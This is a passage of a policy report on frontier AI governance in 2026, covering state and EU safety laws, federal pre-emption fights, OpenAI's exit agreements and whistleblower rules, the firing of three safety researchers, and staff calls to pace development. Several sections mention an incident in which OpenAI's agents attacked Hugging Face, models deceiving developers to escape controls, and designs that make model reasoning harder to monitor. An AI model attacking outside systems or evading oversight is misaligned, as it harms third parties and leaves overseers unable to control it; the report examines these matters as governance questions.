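Voluntary codes in other industries have a longer record. Responsible Care, which the US chemical manufacturers' association adopted after the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal, committed members to codes on pollution and safety but did not punish those that fell short. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies. Dirtier companies were more likely to belong, and members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the group's reputation without doing the work. In AI, members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% on the 2023 commitments, compared with 40.7% for other signatories, but those scores measure disclosure.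 AI has no public record of harm comparable to the data on toxic releases, although laws that require companies to report incidents could begin to create one.

### California's SB 53

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had pointed out that a company could break its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, changed this in California from 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

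SB 53 covers misalignment fairly directly. A company's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

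The definition of a critical incident is narrow, however. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe that has happened. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the deception category could have required OpenAI to report the incident, and lawyers could argue about whether the incident qualified.

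A bigger weakness is that the company writes the rules it must follow. It can relax them at any time if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement would have made little difference when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, because the company announced the change and explained it at length.

Companies can also write one document to comply with the law and keep a separate, better-known one. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 but kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* judged more comprehensive. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. If the state can hold a company only to its compliance document, the company can rewrite the more ambitious one without legal risk. SaferAI says it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

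California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns an alleged failure to follow internal policies, the kind of conduct SB 53 was meant to punish. But the suit is based on older laws, so it may end without a ruling on what a safety framework requires.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a tougher bill than California's SB 53. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban on such releases, cut the fines by about 90%, and brought the act close to SB 53.

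New York's law still requires companies to publish a framework and follow it, on nearly the same terms as California's. It goes further by setting a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident and by creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. The office may matter more than the deadline, because someone has to read the frameworks closely enough to notice when a company departs from one.

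### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a recognised way to show that they comply, and it counts loss of control among those risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still satisfy the Act by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

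A signatory must give the EU's AI Office its framework and a report on each model it brings to market. The public may see only summaries, so Europe gives the public less transparency than California does. But the framework must meet criteria the company did not choose, and a regulator can ask questions about it.

The code's signatories also promise, much as companies did at Seoul, to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic therefore still has a version of the commitment it withdrew from its own policy in February 2026, although Anthropic also defines what "acceptable" means. The code is weakest on internal use, because the Act applies to models that companies place on the European market. It is doubtful how far the Act reaches a research model that nobody intends to sell, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

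The three sets of rules differ most in what a violation can cost.

| Rules | Can a company weaken its framework? | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Yes, on similar terms | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
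| EU AI Act and code | Only if the new version still meets the code's criteria | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, and fines possible since August 2026 |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion. A $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of that company's revenue, so the American laws depend mainly on publicity and the threat of further litigation.

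Other states are also starting to seek outside checks. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California passed laws in autumn 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. These laws address the same need as the Accord's third layer, but they are legally binding.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress has not passed a comparable law, and politicians in Washington have tried several times to stop states from passing their own, which lawyers call pre-emption. The first big attempt failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes two later attempts. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and cut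 off some federal broadband money to states whose laws it considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard. That framework would create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, and Congress has not enacted it.

A president cannot repeal a state's law, as Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argued in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), but pressure can still weaken or block one. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. After it passed a House committee without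 dissent, the White House wrote to a state senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

Proposals in Congress have become steadily less restrictive toward the states. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a House draft that would block state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states objected to such a block. In July, the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers models of the same scale as SB 53 and calls for internal risk management and independent evaluation. It would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations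 on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that she was planning disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, but Trahan may not need his support, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Such a law could still lead to disputes over which state laws count as stronger.

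Anthropic drafted its own AI safety bill and was circulating it in Congress before Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic responded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

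### Lobbying for and against the laws

The companies' positions on these laws help test their promises, since a company that means to keep a commitment loses little when the law requires it. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that came before SB 53. Anthropic first asked for amendments that weakened the bill, then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including some at companies that opposed the bill, urged Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it.

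Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by complying with federal or European arrangements. In New York, the campaign group Leading the Future spent heavily against Alex Bores, the legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. The group's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who later signed the Accord for OpenAI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

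Trade associations do much of the remaining lobbying against state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

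Its president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument when he told a conference in December that fifty sets of rules and definitions can burden small companies most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Butler accepted the case for a common standard but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia objected to any long freeze, saying that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The burden on small companies is a weak argument against SB 53, because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The three sets of rules already overlap enough that a frontier company could probably satisfy most of them with one careful framework.

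The companies' early frameworks seem to have helped legislators. A state could require every large developer to have the kind of document that several had already published, without first settling what safe AI development looks like. This is also why the American laws are so easy to satisfy. They require the document but let the companies decide what goes in it, and the one clause that would have forbidden an unreasonably dangerous release was dropped during negotiations in New York.

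As of December 2026, the joint promises remain voluntary, and the Accord's first deadlines fall at the end of the month. SB 53 and the EU's rules are in force, the RAISE Act is about to take effect, and Congress has not overridden any of the state laws.

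## Whether staff are free to warn

California can penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework only if the state learns of the breach, and the company's staff are best placed to report it. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff choose between the right to criticise the company and shares they had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units of equity that vested, or became theirs, over time. A departing employee's vested units could be worth millions of dollars. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed what people had to do to keep them:

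1. OpenAI sent departing staff a letter that required anyone with vested units to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", according to Vox's reporting as quoted by mhlakhani (2024).
2. The exit papers also barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, as Piper wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2024).
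3. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticized the company, could lose all their vested units.

OpenAI asked departing staff to keep quiet in exchange for equity they already owned. Companies often pay departing staff for silence, but they usually offer something extra, such as severance pay. Some OpenAI staff had only a week to decide, and most signed, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports people who report dangers at AI companies.

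Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to cancel equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. In a court declaration the next year, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely, so his signature does not prove that he knew about the clause. But the 60-day letter stated its condition plainly, so it is hard to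 believe that nobody in senior management understood it.

OpenAI gave way on 23 May 2024, within a week of Vox's first report, and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the old ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", CNBC reported. In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticize the employee. Even if few people have mutual agreements, the exception may matter because senior people are more likely to negotiate them and tend to know the most.

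OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is only a partial defence, because the threat worked as long as people believed it. The secrecy clause also kept outsiders from learning why so few former employees spoke. That summer, whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reported that Republican senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman what OpenAI had changed so that staff could warn federal regulators without penalty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Kwon repeated the promise not to enforce the clauses, with the same exception, in a letter to five other senators.

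People who still worked at OpenAI faced restraints that were less formal. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He described a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. Kokotajlo is one of OpenAI's harshest critics, but he believed at the time that he had given up the right to a large sum to say such things.

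### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew the clauses, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for four broader commitments. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name, and the four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal.

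The table compares their four principles with what OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted.

| Principle | What the companies adopted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against criticism about risks, and no threat to vested pay | OpenAI dropped the clauses from its standard exit papers in May 2024, and Anthropic renounced them in severance agreements that July | OpenAI kept its mutual agreements |
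| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI has an anonymous reporting line | OpenAI's compliance team runs the line and decides what to pass on to the board, and no independent body receives reports |
| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent body, while protecting trade secrets | OpenAI promises not to punish good-faith reports to managers or government bodies | The promise does not extend to the public or to private safety groups |
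| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | OpenAI's policy notes that EU law sometimes protects this | OpenAI makes no such promise of its own |

The signatories accepted that staff should use an anonymous process before going public, once an adequate one exists, and that companies may protect their trade secrets. One of them, William Saunders, distinguished trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets are facts that would help another organisation copy a system. Confidential information is a much wider category that also includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. A company that treats the two alike can silence a warning about poor monitoring to protect a model's design.

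### Company policies on raising concerns

According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, in October 2024 OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns. A year later most of its competitors had not done the same. In the Future of Life Institute's survey *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer.

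In December 2025, Anthropic published the part of its reporting policy that covers violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI found it unclear how this part fitted with Anthropic's other internal rules and how far it covered contractors and research partners. The right to report violations also became less useful two months later, when Anthropic removed many of the firm commitments it could have violated.

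OpenAI issued a longer version of its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026, after AIWI and a group of experts sent it criticisms of the first. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. OpenAI (2026) prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating the person. Staff can report anonymously, and OpenAI says it cannot see the data that would identify them.

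OpenAI's policy separates misconduct from concerns about AI safety. If an employee reports misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of a safety policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, investigate, and give an update within 30 days. If the employee reports that a model seems dangerous, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can then close the matter or take it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation.

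The difference is sensible because whether someone stole money is a question of fact, whereas experts can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe enough. But the process mostly checks who made a decision and what they knew, so the compliance team could find that the process worked even if well-informed executives took a reckless risk.

AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. The EU's code of practice encourages companies to remind workers of the policy every year and suggests publishing it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

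### What the law protects

Legal protection matters more than company policy when the company itself retaliates, because a company can rewrite its own policy. The table lists the main laws and proposals that deal with AI.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's duties | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
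| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public | Federal authorities, Congress, or people in charge at the company |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public |

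SB 53 addresses part of the complaint in the 2024 letter by protecting warnings about serious dangers even if the company has broken no law. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors quarterly. If a covered employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

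But SB 53 covers few people. It doesn't protect contractors, or a product engineer who notices a dangerous test, because assessing such risks is not part of the engineer's job. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of law. The risk must also be catastrophic, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face might have struggled to show that it met this definition.

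Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect more people than SB 53 does and apply in every state. Congress does not appear to have passed it, and in October 2026 members of the House were still asking OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers.

European law goes furthest in protecting people who speak publicly. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened a channel for confidential reports about breaches of the AI Act, and since August 2026 the directive has protected people who report them from retaliation. According to OpenAI's policy, the directive may also protect someone who goes to the media or a civil society group if they have already reported the problem and nobody has acted in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if they reasonably believe that the authorities would expose them to retaliation or that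 someone might destroy the evidence. These terms come close to the letter's fourth principle, but OpenAI applies them only in EU countries where it has at least 50 employees, so a researcher in San Francisco cannot rely on them.

### Talking to outside safety groups

None of the American laws or proposals protects an employee who takes a concern to a private research group such as METR or Redwood Research. OpenAI's policy has the same gap. Staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", but the policy defines outside authorities as government bodies. It also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct.

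This gap matters because outside groups often know more about misalignment than any regulator does. They can tell an employee whether a strange test result is alarming, and AI companies increasingly ask them for help. An employee needs the company's permission to work with them, and that permission may be hard to prove if a manager gave it in conversation or the rules changed halfway through a project.

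Companies have reasons to limit these conversations. People at outside groups talk to several companies and sometimes change jobs, and a leaked model design could help a less careful developer catch up. A general right to tell METR anything would therefore be hard to defend. A written list of what staff may share, and through which channels, would protect staff as well as company secrets.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

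In 2026, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and OpenAI added no further security measures. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* based this account on messages its reporters had seen and on interviews with employees, who stayed anonymous because they were not authorised to speak.

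The two employees told the newspaper that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company took any report about security seriously and had internal channels for safety issues, but needed to move faster. OpenAI's August report on the incident had already conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, according to *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone).

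Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished the two employees. They were free to warn their superiors and did, but the warnings achieved nothing until an accident proved them right. An anonymous report to the compliance team might not have done better, because the people in charge of the tests already knew about the problem and had decided to go ahead. The compliance team could have taken the matter to the board's safety committee, which had the power to intervene, but the policy didn't require the team to do so.

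### The October dismissals

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Korbak and Wang, over contact with outsiders. All three had worked on the 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve monitorability, the extent to which humans can follow what a model is doing, chiefly by reading its written reasoning. At OpenAI, Balesni promoted an agreement among companies on monitorability. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases and signed the July letter on pacing. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

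The investigation caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, who oversees research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, to help analyse the records. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

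On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found on some of the phones that the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

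OpenAI's first statement accused the three fired safety researchers of violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns and said it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

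OpenAI has not published the details of its findings. The table therefore relies on what each researcher recalls hearing about the reasons.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has added publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | A breach of trust, because he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Close contact with METR's team was part of his job, and he tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals |
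| Balesni | OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property | He had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, removed sensitive details first, and kept his managers informed | The same comment on Signal |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | The executive's account had been open to her for recruiting, and she had asked OpenAI to end the access; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

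Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they add that they were not The Information's source and had no reason to be, since the article harmed their own work on limits that companies could share. They also mention a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and say that OpenAI never raised it with them. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

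OpenAI's claim that it had clear rules is partly right, because the January policy already warned staff against unapproved communication channels and Signal was unapproved. It is much less clear whether the researchers' disclosures were unauthorised, because Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI had approved their contact with Greenblatt. The disappearing messages make this harder to resolve, since neither investigators nor the researchers can show that the deleted messages were harmless. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is true.

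All three were outspoken about safety. That looks suspicious, but the pattern would be much the same whether OpenAI wanted to silence critics or sincerely believed it had found a leak, because a company that suspected an outside safety group of leaking would first question the people who talk to such groups. Wang's case fits the leak explanation less well, since her stated offence had nothing to do with Greenblatt. OpenAI also says it found more than the researchers have acknowledged, but it has given outsiders no evidence for this.

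The effect on other employees does not depend on OpenAI's motive. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that OpenAI objected in his exit call to how much he spoke to outside safety groups. An employee who believes him has good reason to avoid such groups. Korbak says former colleagues have told the three they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. OpenAI responds that spirited and critical debates about safety happen there every day. Both could be true, because people may still argue freely in meetings while avoiding outsiders.

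If any of the three researchers sued under SB 53, the conversations with Greenblatt would not count as protected reports. The researcher would have to show that OpenAI retaliated for something said inside the company, such as Korbak's complaint about METR's access, and that the complaint concerned a danger serious enough for the law to cover.

### What the researchers asked for

The letter of 8 October contained three recommendations:

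1. OpenAI should keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR.
2. OpenAI and its competitors should not adopt designs that make models harder to monitor, as long as they rely on monitoring for safety.
3. OpenAI should protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, and write down how staff may work with those groups.

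OpenAI acted on the first on 16 November, when it signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, an evaluation group that Balesni helped found. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so the researchers' fear that OpenAI would drop METR has not come true. But Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. The terms also limit what Apollo can publish from its conversations with staff.

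On the second recommendation, OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". This is weaker than the researchers' request that each company refrain, because OpenAI's wording would let it wait until the others agree.

The third recommendation would have been the easiest for OpenAI to adopt, but OpenAI did not address the request for written rules in its reply. It said only that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations, which Korbak, Balesni and Wang would also have said of themselves in August.

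### Questions from Congress

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. According to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026), they complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated 31 August, had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

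The representatives set a deadline of 13 November. There is no public sign that OpenAI answered by then, though it may have replied privately. Casar had already complained in September that OpenAI was unwilling to provide information he had requested, and as a member of the minority he could not force it to. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that the new Democratic majorities will gain the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027. A committee could then demand the findings of OpenAI's investigation, which would probably do more to settle the dispute than another exchange of public statements.

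### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. The year before, a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stolen details of its technology from staff discussions, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reported that Aschenbrenner was among the employees who thought OpenAI's security was too weak.

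In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo about the danger of foreign spies stealing OpenAI's secrets and later shared it with some board members. He said the company gave him a formal warning for this. The alleged leak involved a different document, about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

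Aschenbrenner's case closely resembles Balesni's. Both men raised concerns with board members, both sent outsiders a document about safety from which they thought they had removed any secrets, and OpenAI denied that either man lost his job because of his concerns. But Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt, while Aschenbrenner relied on what he described as normal company practice. Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI reprimanded him for going to the board, whereas Balesni understood that senior people supported his work.

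OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns six months after it fired Aschenbrenner. The policy made it clearer how staff could raise concerns with managers, the compliance team and the government, but it did not explain when they could show a safety document to an outside expert. Two years later, OpenAI and its staff were again arguing about when such sharing was allowed.

As of December 2026, OpenAI no longer requires former employees to stay silent to keep their vested shares, and California law protects some safety staff who warn the authorities. Staff still need their employer's permission to speak to outside safety groups. OpenAI has published no evidence for its case against the three researchers.

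## The 2026 staff campaigns to slow and limit development

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement about the pace of AI development, including Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI later dismissed in October. Earlier staff protests had mostly set employees against their own managers, but these signatories addressed their request to the US government, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

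### What the July statement asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world deliberately control how fast automated AI development advances. Its main reason was that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems.

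The statement had 1,224 signatures within about a day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He quotes a count from the evening of 28 July of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google. That was 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on the number of employees on LinkedIn. Almost nobody from xAI signed.

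Senior people signed at much higher rates. They included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Mark Chen and Saachi Jain, who run research and safety at OpenAI, also signed.

The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, though CNN's headline described the statement as a call for a slowdown. A company that slows alone falls behind its rivals, and it will agree to slow with them only if it can check that they are slowing too. The signatories wrote that the world has no tools for this yet. The tools take time to prepare, so it would be too late to start once a slowdown is urgent.

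The wording also made signing easier. As Mowshowitz points out, people could support preparation without believing that the time to slow had come or agreeing on how bad the dangers were. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether slowing would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it.

Despite this breadth of support, neither the signatories nor the two companies promised to do anything. OpenAI said in its endorsement that pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". Some signatories had the authority to slow their own companies immediately but said competition prevented it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, was one of the few to ask more of the industry. He wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

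### Coxon's resignation and the September appeals

Jacob Coxon went further than the July statement when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces his argument that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives tone this down in public.

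Coxon thought many people at OpenAI kept building AI because they had not taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build it first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take. He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts were earnest. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms humans in a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

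Several colleagues then spoke publicly under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He considered the risk from present models low, but said of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Julie Steele of OpenAI said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before Coxon, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". Six people told the New York Times that some staff were privately urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.

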